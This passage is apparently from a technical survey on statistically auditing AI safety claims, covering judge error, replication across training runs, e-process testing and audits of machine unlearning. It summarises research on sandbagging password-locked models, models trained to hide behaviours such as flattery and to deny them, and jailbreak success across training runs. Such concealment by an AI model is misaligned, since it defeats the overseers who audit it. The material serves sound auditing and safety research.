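If an audit finds no failures, the auditor cannot estimate ρ from the outcomes because they are all the same. The auditor could instead estimate it on a positive control, or cautiously count each template as one trial. For 300 clean answers from 30 templates, counting by template raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 1 percent to 9.5 percent. For intermediate cases, Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, in which the failure rate varies between templates, because putting $n_{\text{eff}}$ into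 an exact binomial formula is only a rough approximation.

Repeated answers to one prompt are also correlated. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) collected 70,080 responses from four models using only 876 prompts, each tried with 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Those responses can show how consistently a model refuses a given prompt, but they provide much less evidence about new prompts than responses to 70,080 different prompts would.

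Reports sometimes mix two units, prompts and responses. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that the model gave a response worse than a fixed refusal on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt. The 95 percent interval for the share of prompts with a bad response is 0.33 to 3.09 percent. Readers cannot work out the share of responses that were bad, which is closer to what users experience.

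### Training runs as the unit of replication

If a claim concerns one released model, the auditor can treat randomly drawn prompts as the trials. A claim about a training method, such as a defence against fine-tuning, covers every model the method might produce, so each training run gives one observation, however many prompts the auditor uses to measure it. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes that, in its own experiments, 200 evaluation questions are no substitute for 200 training seeds. A seed is a number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the order of the data.

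An auditor can use a permutation test to assess whether a defence has an effect. Suppose the auditor fine-tunes three models that have the defence and three that don't, and measures each one's rate of harmful answers. If the defence had no effect, the labels "defended" and "undefended" would be arbitrary. The auditor calculates the difference between the two groups for each of the 20 ways to label three of the six models "defended". The p-value is the share of these differences that are at least as large as the observed one.

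Six models can be split into three defended and three undefended in 20 ways, so a one-sided permutation test cannot give a p-value below 1/20, or 0.05, even if every defended model does better than every undefended one. In a two-sided test, the minimum is 0.10. Asking each model another 10,000 questions would not change these limits. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (Bounite and Iklassov, 2026) gives the two-sided minimum as 0.029 with four runs a side and 0.0022 with six. A t-test could give a smaller p-value with three runs a side, but it assumes that the results follow a normal distribution, which three runs are too few to check.

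The auditor can also pair the runs, for example by using the same seeds with and without the defence. The test then uses every possible combination of signs for the pairs' differences. Pairing removes variation that the two runs share, but with three pairs the one-sided p-value cannot be lower than 1/8, and getting below 0.05 requires at least five pairs.

Training runs that use the same recipe can differ a lot. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned models five times each with the same data and settings. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) used only two seeds and found differences of up to 2.3 percentage points in the rate of unsafe answers and up to 8 points in the refusal of harmless requests. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that variation between training runs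 was roughly twice the sampling error that papers usually report.

Pretraining also adds variation, which takes much more compute to measure. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used 75 pretraining runs, three for each of 25 datasets. They gave each model the same safety training with two seeds, which made 150 models of a billion parameters each. They then sampled 20 responses from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and calculated how often each prompt got past the model's refusals.

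These rates had an average correlation of 0.984 between two models from the same pretraining run. The correlation fell to 0.811 between models pretrained on the same data with different seeds, and to 0.779 between models pretrained on different data. When the pretraining seed changed, the best of 91 attack templates stayed the best in only 27 percent of comparisons. An auditor who tunes an attack on one model therefore cannot assume it is the strongest attack on another model made with the same recipe.

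The overall rate at which jailbreaks worked depended more on the data. Chang and colleagues attribute 49 percent of its variance to the dataset, 32 percent to the pretraining run and 19 percent to the seed for safety training. Repeating only the safety training would therefore have shown less than half of the variation between models trained on the same data. They tested only small models, so the shares may differ for large ones.

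Several measurements from one run do not count as several runs. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) started 312 training runs from saved checkpoints of 27 earlier runs. Their statistical model accounts for the similarity between runs with the same origin instead of treating all 312 as independent.

### Errors by the judge

Most audits produce too many answers for people to read, so another language model usually judges which ones are harmful. Let TPR now be the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and FPR the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. If the true rate of harmful answers is θ, the judge will on average flag a share of

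$$\theta\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-\theta)\cdot\text{FPR}.$$

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the flagged share is a biased estimate of θ unless the judge is perfect. False flags and missed harmful answers both affect an audit that requires zero flags. If the judge flags 1 percent of harmless answers, a model that never gives a harmful answer has only a 5 percent chance of completing 299 trials without a flag. If the judge never flags a harmless answer but misses half of the harmful ones, the auditor needs 598 clean trials instead of 299.

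An auditor who knows both error rates can correct for them, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends. Solving the formula for θ gives

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\text{flagged share}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}} .$$

If the judge flags 3 percent of answers and has a true positive rate of 80 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent, the estimated rate of harmful answers is 2.5 percent.

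In practice the auditor has to estimate the judge's error rates from answers that people have labelled, and these estimates are uncertain too. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, include this uncertainty in a certification test. To certify that the rate of harm is below α, they convert α into a flagged share,

$$\alpha'=\text{FPR}+(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\,\alpha ,$$

and then subtract a margin of 1.645 standard errors for a test at the 5 percent level. The model passes if its flagged share is below the result. The squared standard error has three parts:

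$$\frac{\alpha'(1-\alpha')}{n_J}+\frac{\alpha^2\,\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{n_1}+\frac{(1-\alpha)^2\,\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{n_0} .$$

Here $n_J$ is the number of answers that only the judge has labelled, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of harmful and harmless answers that people have labelled.

Suppose α is 1 percent and the judge labels 10,000 answers. From 100 harmful and 500 harmless answers labelled by people, the auditor estimated the judge's TPR at 80 percent and its FPR at 1 percent. Then α′ is 1.79 percent, but the margin lowers the passing mark to 1.03 percent. The judge would flag about 1 percent of the answers from a model that never gives a harmful one, so that model could easily fail. More than 90 percent of the squared standard error comes from estimating the FPR from only 500 harmless answers. If the auditor knew the judge's error rates exactly, the passing mark would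 be 1.57 percent.

The formula uses a normal approximation, which is rough when the 500 harmless answers contain only five false alarms. For rare harms, having people check every flagged answer is often simpler and removes most false alarms. The auditor then only has to estimate how many harmful answers the judge misses, and can do so using harmful answers from a positive control.

Using several judges improves accuracy less when they tend to make the same errors. If three judges are each right 80 percent of the time and make independent errors, a majority vote is right 89.6 percent of the time. If they always make the same errors, the vote is right 80 percent of the time. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared the predicted and actual accuracy of panels made up of copies of one model. Predictions that assumed independent errors had median errors of 7.8 and 9.3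 percentage points on two datasets. Allowing for correlated errors reduced these to 0.8 and 0.4 points.

Judges can also react to irrelevant details. Bounite and Iklassov asked seven language models to allow or block 98 actions proposed by AI agents, then presented the same evidence in a different order. Six of the seven changed their decisions on 17 to 91 percent of the actions. An auditor should therefore measure a judge's error rates in the format the audit uses.

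Scoring software can give wrong results even when it doesn't use a judge. In the same study, a model server rejected all 400 requests in a run because of a formatting error, and the benchmark reported an attack success rate of zero. An auditor who counted such runs as clean trials would certify any model after 299 crashes. The auditor should record failed runs separately and report how many there were.

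### Planting known violations

A power calculation assumes that the attack and the judge work as intended. The auditor can test this by running the whole audit on positive controls and counting how often it detects the violation.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, describe one way to build models for this purpose. They fine-tune a model to show certain capabilities only when the prompt contains a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. An auditor without the password tries to recover the capabilities, and anyone with it can check what the model can really do. They found that fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to recover the capabilities completely. Fine-tuning may be less reliable when no good demonstrations exist, for instance if the model is more capable than the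 people who would write them.

*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) also uses a control that is harder to unlock, a model with a second layer of training that changes its internal activations as well as its answers when the password is missing. The paper's method for recovering the capability does not use the password, because an evaluator who had the password would not need the method.

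Detection rates depend heavily on the method used to plant the violation. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and trained them not to admit to the behaviour. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The agent found the behaviour in 35.5 percent of its runs with ordinary chat access and in 58.0 percent with the best additional tool, which has another model write many varied texts for the audited model to continue.

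With that tool, the agent succeeded in more than 80 percent of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. The tool helped much less on models that had learned from example conversations, and barely at all after stronger training against confession. Success also depended on the behaviour. With ordinary chat access, the agent found a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but excessive deference to users in only 17. An auditor who used only easy controls would greatly overestimate the audit's power.

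The number of controls also limits what the auditor can conclude. If an audit detects all of 10 independent controls, the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence only that the audit's detection rate is above 74 percent. To show a rate above 90 percent with the same confidence, the audit would have to detect all of 29 controls. Repeating the audit on one control measures how much its results vary but does not show whether it would detect other violations.

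An auditor should also plant violations at different rates and report the lowest rate that the audit reliably detects. Suppose an audit of the claim "at most 1 percent" samples 300 responses and rejects the claim if seven or more fail. The audit has 80 percent power only when the true rate is at least about 3 percent. If the judge misses half of the harmful answers, the true rate must be about 6 percent for the same power. A colleague could check the smallest detectable rate with a password-locked model by secretly adding the password to a chosen share of the prompts.

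Bounite and Iklassov measured detection in this way for a test of defences against attacks on AI agents. In recorded results from repeated runs of one agent, they changed some successful attacks to failures, as if a defence had stopped them. A permutation test with six runs per side always detected a 3-percentage-point drop in the attack success rate, and detected a 2-point drop 74.5 percent of the time. A test that compared single runs detected these drops only 29.5 and 12.8 percent of the time, respectively. Because they planted the effect in the results and not in a model, the experiment measures the power of the statistical test but not of the attacks.

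### Testing by betting

Auditors rarely follow a fixed plan. They look at early results, concentrate on weak spots, and stop when they have seen enough. Ordinary p-values do not account for this, so an auditor who recalculates the p-value after every trial and never stops testing will eventually reject a true claim.

An e-process is a running measure of evidence that stays valid when a tester checks the results repeatedly and chooses when to stop. It starts at 1 and never becomes negative. If the null hypothesis is true, its expected value is at most 1 at whatever point the tester stops. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is then at most α. A tester who rejects the null hypothesis when the e-process reaches 20 will therefore reject a true one at most 5 percent of the time.

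The e-process works like the winnings of a gambler who starts with one pound and bets against the null hypothesis. Suppose the claim is that at most 1 percent of answers are harmful, and the auditor bets that the rate is 5 percent. After each trial, the auditor multiplies the winnings by the probability of the outcome at 5 percent, divided by its probability at 1 percent:

$$\text{failure: }\frac{0.05}{0.01}=5,\qquad \text{pass: }\frac{0.95}{0.99}\approx 0.96 .$$

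If the true rate is exactly 1 percent, the expected multiplier is 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 0.9596 = 1, so the auditor breaks even on average. If the rate is lower, the auditor loses on average. After three failures and 40 passes, the winnings are 125 × 0.192, or 24, which is enough to reject the claim. The auditor can reject it after two failures within the first 7 trials, three within the first 47, four within the first 87, or five within the first 127.

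The test's power depends on which rate the auditor bets on. If the true rate is 5 percent, the winnings from a bet on 5 percent reach 20 after roughly 75 trials on average. If the true rate is 2 percent, the claim is still false, but the winnings from that bet shrink in the long run, because they grow only when the true rate is above 2.5 percent. A bet on 2 percent would grow, but it would take roughly 770 trials to reach 20. An auditor who is unsure which rate to bet on can put half of the starting money on each and add the winnings together, because a weighted average of e-processes is also an e-process.

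The auditor may also change the bet, or test a different group of inputs, after seeing earlier results. But the auditor has to place each bet before seeing its outcome and draw the input at random from a group that the claim covers. Picking a single prompt already known to fail does not test a claim about groups.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* compares several betting strategies. The simplest fixes the alternative rate in advance, and another updates it from earlier results. With either strategy, the auditor can also spread the starting money over bets that begin at different times, in case it takes a while to find a weak group. In the paper's simulations, the auditor who both updated the rate and spread the money had the most power.

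### The model's null and the auditor's null

If the winnings never reach 20, the auditor has not refuted the claim, but this alone is not evidence that the claim is true. The paper therefore adds a second bet. Let $r(G)$ be the failure rate in a group of inputs $G$, and $q$ the highest rate that the claim allows. The model's null is the worst-case claim, $r(G)\le q$ for every group above a minimum size. The auditor's null says that the auditor's search will succeed. If $G_t$ is the group that the auditor tests at trial $t$, and $m$ is the auditor's search budget, then

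$$\text{for some }\tau\le m,\quad r(G_t)>q\ \text{ for every } t\ge\tau .$$

The auditor's null is that within $m$ trials the auditor will have settled on groups that fail too often. Rejecting it means that the model has passed this particular audit. Rejecting the model's null means that the model has a group that fails too often. The two nulls cannot both be true, so the auditor can run both tests at the 5 percent level without correcting for multiple testing.

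The paper proves that no valid test of the auditor's null has useful power before trial $m$, because two searches could produce identical results until then and only one of them go on to find a failing group. The auditor therefore starts the second bet at trial $m$, and this time wins money when the model passes. With a failure-rate limit of 1 percent, an auditor who bets that the model never fails multiplies the winnings by 1/0.99 after each pass and loses everything after a failure. The winnings reach 20 after 299 passes in a row, the same number as in the zero-failure bound. Betting on a failure rate of 0.2 percent takes 373 passes in a row to reach 20, but a failure doesn't wipe out the winnings.

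Whether such a pass shows that the model is robust depends on the auditor's search strategy. The paper calls a strategy asymptotically consistent if, whenever a failing group exists, the strategy eventually settles on failing groups. By the main theorem, with a consistent strategy, as $m$ grows without limit, the auditor's null is true exactly when the model's null is false. One direction holds for any auditor, because finding a failing group proves that one exists. The other direction requires consistency, because a weak search can miss a failing group and pass a model that isn't robust.

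Some strategies meet this condition. An auditor can sample inputs at random, train a model to predict where failures occur, and keep exploring while testing the groups that look worst. But the theorem is asymptotic and does not establish how large $m$ must be for a given system.

The paper tested its procedures on 448 graduate-level science questions with simulated answers. The claim was that the simulated system reached 85 percent accuracy in every large enough group, but in some versions it was much less accurate in chemistry. An auditor who knew where the weakness was could refute the claim in as few as 15 to 25 observations. Such small samples were enough only because the gap was large, with accuracy in chemistry as low as 25 to 40 percent in the worst version. Auditors who fixed their sampling plan in advance often passed the flawed systems. The paper treats these passes as mathematically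 correct results of those audits, but warns that readers could mistake them for evidence of robustness.

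## Testing the claim that training data has been forgotten

An auditor can reuse most of a privacy audit to test a developer's claim that a model has forgotten some of its training data. Under certified unlearning, ε and δ limit how reliably any test can distinguish the unlearned model from one that a reference algorithm trained only on the retain set. The main difference from differential privacy is that the guarantee covers removing a whole set of data at once instead of a single record, so auditors need a different way to turn correct guesses into a lower bound on ε.

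### Auditing an unlearning method

Sarmasarkar and colleagues assume an adversary who knows the training and unlearning algorithms, the initial weights and the order in which training uses the data. The adversary does not know which data was in the forget set or what noise the algorithms add, and sees only the final model's behaviour.

The auditor first sets aside a pool of data and divides it into equal batches. For CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the pool held 4,500 of the 45,000 training images. The audit then has six steps.

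1. The auditor selects half of the batches at random.
2. The auditor trains a model on the retain set plus the selected batches, then runs the unlearning algorithm to remove the selected batches. The model never sees the other half of the pool.
3. The adversary examines the unlearned model and labels some batches "forgotten" and the same number "never seen". It may abstain on the rest.
4. The auditor counts the correct labels. This count is the overlap score, and blind guessing gets half of the labels right on average.
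5. The auditor repeats the first four steps with new random selections and averages the scores.
6. The auditor converts the average into a lower bound on ε.

The adversary practises on 50 additional models to make good guesses. For each image, it records the probability $p$ that each model assigns to the correct label and converts it to $\ln(p/(1-p))$. It fits one bell curve to the values from models that unlearned the image and another to the values from models that never saw it. In the audit, it checks which curve fits the new model's value better. If the values do not follow bell curves, the guesses will be worse, but the bound will still be valid because it depends only on the number of correct guesses.

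### From correct guesses to a bound

If the method satisfies the certified claim with δ = 0, the models from any two selections are within 2ε of each other, because each is within ε of the same reference model. The adversary's guesses depend on the selection only through the model, so the same limit applies to them. The guesses therefore satisfy local differential privacy with parameter 2ε, which means that changing the selection (the secret input) can change the probability of any guess by a factor of at most $e^{2\varepsilon}$.

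Let $V$ be the overlap score, $M$ the number of possible selections, and $P_0(v)$ the probability of scoring at least $v$ by blind guessing. Then

$$\Pr[V\ge v]\;\le\;\frac{e^{2\varepsilon}M}{e^{2\varepsilon}+M-1}\,P_0(v).$$

There are 20 ways to select three of six batches, so random guessing labels all six correctly 5 percent of the time. If ε is 1, no adversary can do so more than 28 percent of the time. The auditor applies a similar limit to the average score over all runs and reports the largest ε that this score rules out with 95 percent confidence.

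An ordinary privacy audit would give a much smaller lower bound on ε from the same guesses, because differential privacy lets the odds shift by a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$ for each record, while certified unlearning allows a factor of only $e^{2\varepsilon}$ for all the records together. If 800 of 1,000 guesses are right, a one-run privacy audit shows that ε is at least 1.25, while the unlearning audit shows that it is at least about 95.

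Sarmasarkar and colleagues also tried an older kind of privacy audit, which compares models made with two fixed forget sets and puts confidence limits on the adversary's error rates. With ten runs, this audit gave a bound of zero even if the adversary made no mistakes. If five runs came from each forget set, for example, each error rate could still be as high as 52 percent.

### Results for methods without a valid proof

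The table shows lower bounds on ε for four unlearning methods that have no valid proof for neural networks. For the first column of results, the auditor drew the pool of images at random. For the second, the auditor drew the pool from classes that were almost absent from the retain set. The last column is for a small model that predicts the next character in Shakespeare's plays.

| Method | Random images | Separate classes | Shakespeare |
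|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 81.5 | 84 | 16.1 |
| Gradient ascent on the forget set, then fine-tuning | 79.5 | 86 | 0.17 |
| Alternating ascent and fine-tuning, various settings | 96 to 101 | 0 to 66 | 0.17 to 14.4 |
| Hessian-based update | 142.5 | 10 | 4.2 |

Gradient ascent changes the weights so that the model predicts the forget set worse. The Hessian-based method uses the curvature of the loss to estimate how the weights would have differed without the forget set, changes them accordingly, and adds a little noise.

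Unlearning can fail even when the model's accuracy on the forget images is low. After gradient ascent, the model classified only about 2.5 percent of the separate-class forget images correctly, but the lower bound on ε was 86.

The bound of 0.17 for ascent on Shakespeare could mean that the method worked or that there was little memorisation to detect. The model had memorised little, since it predicted its training text with about 56 percent accuracy and new text with about 53 percent. But the same attack gave a bound of 16.1 after fine-tuning alone, and this positive control makes the low result for ascent more credible.

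The proof for the Hessian-based method assumes a convex loss, so it does not cover neural networks. The audit's bound of 142.5 shows how badly the guarantee can fail without that assumption. Even convexity may not be enough, because many proofs also require the curvature of each example's loss to stay between a fixed minimum and a fixed maximum. Pandey and colleagues show that ridge regression, one of the simplest convex methods, cannot meet both conditions when it has about as many parameters as examples.

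Adding more noise to the Hessian-based method lowered the bound but made the model less accurate. With five times as much noise, the bound fell to 28.5 and accuracy on test images fell from 51 to 42 percent. With ten times as much, the bound fell to 0.2 and accuracy to 19 percent. *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (2025) reports a similar trade-off. Its adversary could tell retrained models from unlearned ones for a representative set of methods, and methods based on differential privacy could prevent this only by making the model nearly useless.

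Fine-tuning and gradient ascent add no noise, so an adversary who knows the initial weights and the order of the data could predict almost exactly which model each forget set will produce. Even a tiny difference between two predictable models makes ε infinite. The high bounds show that these methods fail the certified definition, but they do not measure how easily an ordinary user could recover the forgotten data.

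### Near-zero bounds for certified methods

The audit also covered two methods whose proofs apply to neural networks. Model clipping limits the size of the weights and adds noise over many steps, then fine-tunes on the retain set. Rewind-to-delete returns to an earlier checkpoint, continues training without the forget set, and adds noise at the end.

The bounds for rewind-to-delete were small, and those for model clipping were about zero even when the guaranteed ε was 100,000. A guarantee that weak offers no protection, so either model clipping removes the data's influence far better than its proof guarantees, or the audit missed a failure.

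The audit had little chance of finding one. It used six batches of 750 images and 100 runs, so even perfect guesses would have given a lower bound on ε of only 3.2, which is too low to contradict a claim of ε = 10, let alone 100,000. The conversion from scores to bounds is also inefficient with so few batches. If the true ε is 0.1, an adversary can average at most 52 percent correct, but it would have to average about 65 percent before the auditor could report a bound of 0.1.

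For gradient ascent, the highest bound fell as the batches grew, from 90 with single images to 65 with batches of 10, 13 with batches of 100 and 1.3 with batches of 500. Even perfect guesses would have given a bound of only 2.9 with batches of 500. An audit with so few batches can therefore detect a bad method, but it makes the method look much better than it is.

Sarmasarkar and colleagues used large batches for the certified methods because noise hides the effect of individual images. They have some evidence for this choice. On a version of model clipping with too little noise for its proof to apply, a simpler attack gave a bound of 0.11 with batches of 750 images and 0.007 with batches of 100.

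The rewind-to-delete model may also have had little to forget. The method's proof requires every training step to use the whole dataset, and the model trained this way classified only about 4 percent of the photographs correctly.

### What the convex experiments reveal

To find out how much of the gap came from the auditor, Sarmasarkar and colleagues used small convex problems, where they could analyse the unlearning methods exactly. They also used a stricter definition of unlearning, which compares the unlearned model with the output of the same algorithm when there is nothing to forget. With this definition, the auditor doesn't have to halve the bound. They trained 50 models of each kind, fitted bell curves to the weights, and drew 200,000 test cases from the curves.

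Output perturbation, which adds Gaussian noise to the trained weights, had a lower bound of 2.5 when the guaranteed ε was 10. A method based on Newton's algorithm, tested on a problem with a single weight, had a lower bound of 2.3 when the guaranteed ε was 100.

Part of each gap comes from how the auditor used the attack. The adversary chose whichever curve fitted better, which makes both kinds of error about equally common. A bound of 2.3 implies that each error rate was about 9 percent. If the two curves have the same width, a stricter threshold with a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 would still recognise about 15 percent of the unlearned models. With the same number of test cases, this threshold would raise the bound for the Newton method to about 6.6. It would raise the bound for output perturbation to about 6.9, much closer to the guaranteed 10.

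Most of the remaining gap for the Newton method comes from the loose bound in its proof. The method adds enough noise to hide the largest difference in weights that the proof allows, but the actual difference was only 22 percent as large. In a test with logistic regression, the actual difference was about 0.003 percent of the largest allowed, and the audit's lower bound on ε was zero. A method like this actually leaks much less than its stated ε permits.

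A near-zero bound can therefore result from a cautious proof or from a weak audit. For the certified neural-network methods, the published results do not show how much each contributed.

### Limits of the audit

The audit tests claims with δ = 0, which a method that hides a difference by adding Gaussian noise cannot satisfy for any finite ε. If the bound for such a method exceeded its claimed ε, the developer could reply that the guarantee allowed a small δ. Sarmasarkar and colleagues derive a version for positive δ, but with thousands of batches it gives no useful bound even if δ is one in ten billion.

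An auditor who wants to test one particular claim can avoid this problem by choosing the rejection score $v$ in advance. Applying the definition of certified unlearning twice gives

$$\Pr[V\ge v]\;\le\;e^{2\varepsilon}P_0(v)+(1+e^{\varepsilon})\,\delta .$$

Suppose the claim is ε = 5 with δ = 0.00001, and the auditor decides to reject it if at least 600 of 1,000 guesses are right. If the claim is true, this will happen less than 0.2 percent of the time, so a single run could refute it. For this δ, a test at the 5 percent level can work only for claims up to about ε = 8.5, because the last term grows with ε.

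Pandey and colleagues state the claim differently. They require that distinguishing an unlearned model from a retrained one be at least as hard as distinguishing two Gaussian distributions whose means are a stated distance apart. This definition suits methods that add Gaussian noise, and it has no δ parameter.

The computation required also limits the audit. For the six-batch version, the adversary must practise on 50 models for each of the 20 possible selections, and the audit itself takes another 100 runs. Each run took at least 45 minutes on one graphics processor, so auditing one setting takes at least 825 hours. The image model was a small network, and the Shakespeare model had only 825,220 weights. Fully training a large language model even 60 times, as the less demanding version of the audit requires, would be impractical. The result also applies to the unlearning method, not to any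 particular released model.

### Closer to the retrained model or to the original?

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of observations come from the same distribution. To test unlearning, an auditor can train many models, unlearn the same data from each, and compare the results with models retrained without that data. Ribero and colleagues found that such a test can reject even retrained models if their training settings differ.

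These rejections are statistically correct, because changing the training settings changes the distribution of models. But the difference is unrelated to the forgotten data. Ideally, the null hypothesis would be that the unlearned model matches a model retrained with some choice of settings. Ribero and colleagues say nobody yet has a practical test of that hypothesis.

Their alternative, from Google, uses three samples: original models $O$, unlearned models $U$ and retrained models $R$. The null hypothesis is

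$$d(U,R)\le d(U,O),$$

where $d$ is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions based on the average values of many functions of the data. The test rejects the hypothesis if the unlearned models are significantly closer to the originals.

In a CIFAR-10 experiment, this test always rejected three of the four unlearning methods: fine-tuning, pruning and selective synaptic dampening, which weakens the weights that matter most for the forget set. The fourth method, which trains the model on random labels for the images in the forget set, passed, as did the retrained models. Ribero (2026) warns in *New framework for auditing machine unlearning* that the experiment used simplified versions of these methods, so it does not show which is best in practice.

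Passing the test does not prove that a model has forgotten the data. If the original model were at 0 on a line and the retrained model at 1, an unlearned model at 0.51 would pass even though it had moved only about halfway. A model at 5 would also pass. Because the null hypothesis is that unlearning worked, a test with too few samples will also pass a bad method.

The choice of distance is another weakness of the test. Ribero explains that MMD detects broad changes well but may miss a local one, such as an unusual output that one person's data causes only in response to a very specific prompt. The paper develops other statistics that are better at finding local differences, but the three-sample test still uses MMD because the necessary theory does not yet exist for the others. A model that has forgotten most of the data but can still reproduce one record might therefore pass.

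### Attacks on individual examples

An auditor looking for traces of a single record needs an attack that treats each example separately. Many evaluations of unlearning instead use an average-case attack, which applies one rule to every example, such as a threshold on the model's confidence. This works poorly because some examples are easier to classify than others. A model will usually recognise an ordinary photograph of a cat whether or not it was in the training data, but it may label a very odd photograph correctly only if it has memorised that photograph. A per-example attack estimates how the model would treat a particular photograph if it had been trained on it and if it had not.

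*Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (Naderloui, Yan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a per-example attack called RULI. The attacker trains 90 practice models and varies the role of each target example, so that about 30 models keep it, 30 unlearn it and 30 are trained without it. The attacker uses these models to estimate how confident a model will be about the example in each role, then queries the real unlearned model and checks which role best fits its answer.

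Naderloui and colleagues compared RULI with an average-case attack on 250 unlearned images and 250 that the model had never seen, all of them easy targets for membership inference. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, RULI's true positive rate was on average about 12 times as high as the other attack's on CIFAR-10 and about 9 times as high on CIFAR-100.

The choice of examples also matters. The next table gives RULI's true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1 percent on CIFAR-10. The last column covers easy targets that the developer unlearned together with an equal number of hard ones.

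| Unlearning method | Random examples | Easy targets |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning, then fine-tuning (ℓ1 Sparse) | 1% | 1.9% |
| Moving away from the old predictions (Scrub) | 3% | 8.5% |
| Gradient ascent, then fine-tuning (GA+) | 7% | 22.8% |
| Ascent and descent together (NegGrad+) | 4% | 18.5% |

Naderloui and colleagues suspect that when a batch mixes examples the model memorised to different degrees, the averaged update changes the model too little to unlearn the easy targets. The problem again did not show up in accuracy. On the mixed forget set, accuracy differed from a retrained model's by 7.5 percentage points after Scrub and 7.8 after GA+, but the attack recognised far more of the easy targets after GA+.

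These rates sound more damaging than the lower bounds on ε they would support. Suppose an attack correctly identifies 50 of 250 unlearned images and wrongly flags 2 of 250 others. If the auditor treats the images as independent, the confidence limits from a standard privacy audit give a lower bound of about 1.7. But the claim places each of the two cases within ε of the same reference, so they can differ by up to 2ε, and the auditor must halve the bound to about 0.8. The attack would refute a claim of ε = 0.5 but not a claim of ε = 1.

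RULI also measures what Naderloui and colleagues call efficacy. The attacker sees one model's answer about an example and must decide whether the model unlearned the example or was trained without it. For the pruning method, the attacker was right 81.1 percent of the time, so pruning did not produce a model that behaved like a retrained one. When the attacker instead had to tell unlearned examples from unseen ones using the unlearned model alone, it was right only 54.4 percent of the time, so pruning did hide which examples the developer had removed.

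The efficacy result has the same weakness as a two-sample test. The comparison model never went through unlearning, so pruning and extra fine-tuning could make the two models differ even if the unlearned model retained nothing about the example. Only the 54.4 percent figure isolates information about which examples the developer removed.

The attack also works on small language models. Naderloui and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M on text from Wikipedia, then unlearned chosen seven-token sequences. RULI's true positive rate reached 54 percent at a false positive rate of 1 percent. The researchers acknowledge that training enough practice models may be impractical for the large models that companies deploy.

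### A metric that scores retraining at zero

An attack can appear to find forgotten data in a model that was never trained on it. Suppose an attack labels every blurry photograph "forgotten", and by chance 60 percent of the forget set is blurry but only 40 percent of the test set is. The attack will seem to work even on a model retrained without the forget set, because it flags more of the forget set than of the test set.

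*Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (Tu, Hu and Ma, 2024) removes this bias by treating the evaluation as a game. An adversary receives an unlearned model and examples from either the forget set or an equally large test set, and must guess which set they came from. Its advantage is the difference between how often it answers "forgotten" for forget-set examples and for test examples, averaged over every way of dividing the data.

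Averaging over every division would take far too long, so Tu and colleagues use a swap test with only two. The auditor trains and unlearns once, then exchanges the forget set and the test set and repeats the procedure. If $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are the differences in the two runs, the advantage is

$$\frac{|\Delta_1+\Delta_2|}{2}.$$

Against a retrained model, the attack on blurry photographs has a difference of 20 percentage points in the first run and −20 in the second, so its advantage is zero. Tu and colleagues prove that every attack has zero expected advantage against retraining. This result doesn't hold for two random divisions that overlap, because an attack that already contained the right answers for those divisions could have an advantage of 1 against any method, including retraining.

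They also derive a limit for certified methods. With δ = 0, the advantage is at most

$$\frac{2(e^{\varepsilon}-1)}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}.$$

At ε = 0.5, the limit on an attack's advantage is 0.49, so an attack that reliably exceeds it would refute the claim. Above about ε = 1.1, the limit is greater than 1, so no attack could exceed it.

Tu and colleagues report unlearning quality, which is 1 minus the advantage of the best attack. On CIFAR-10, retraining scored 0.993, but a model that had unlearned nothing scored 0.587. They attribute the latter score partly to weak attacks. All four attacks they tried test each example separately, so none could combine weak evidence from many examples.

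An auditor should therefore compare each score with the score for no unlearning, which acts as a positive control. Fine-tuning only the last layer scored 0.574, no better than no unlearning. Selective synaptic dampening scored 0.888, the best of the approximate methods, although Google's relative test always rejected it. The experiments used different versions of the method and forget sets of different sizes, and they measured different things. A method can withstand these four attacks and still leave the model closer to the original than to a retrained one.

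## Testing the claim that a capability has been removed

Removing data from a model does not always remove the knowledge in that data, because a model can infer some facts it never saw and learn others very quickly. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, trained language models on Wikipedia with and without certain articles, then tested them on facts found only in those articles. For each fact, they divided the probability of the correct answer by the average probability of several plausible wrong ones. For some facts, this ratio was above 1 even in the model that had never seen the article, which could work out the answer from related articles or general knowledge.

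Such answers count against a claim that a capability is gone, though not against a claim that the model has forgotten an article. Fast learning also counts against a claim that a capability is gone. Rosati and colleagues compared how quickly small models learned to tell world news from business news. A pretrained model with no practice at this task needed about 75 updates, while a model with random weights had not learned it after 1,000. An auditor therefore has to ask how much effort an attacker needs to get the capability out of the model, and whether a model that never had it would take any more.

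### Repeated sampling

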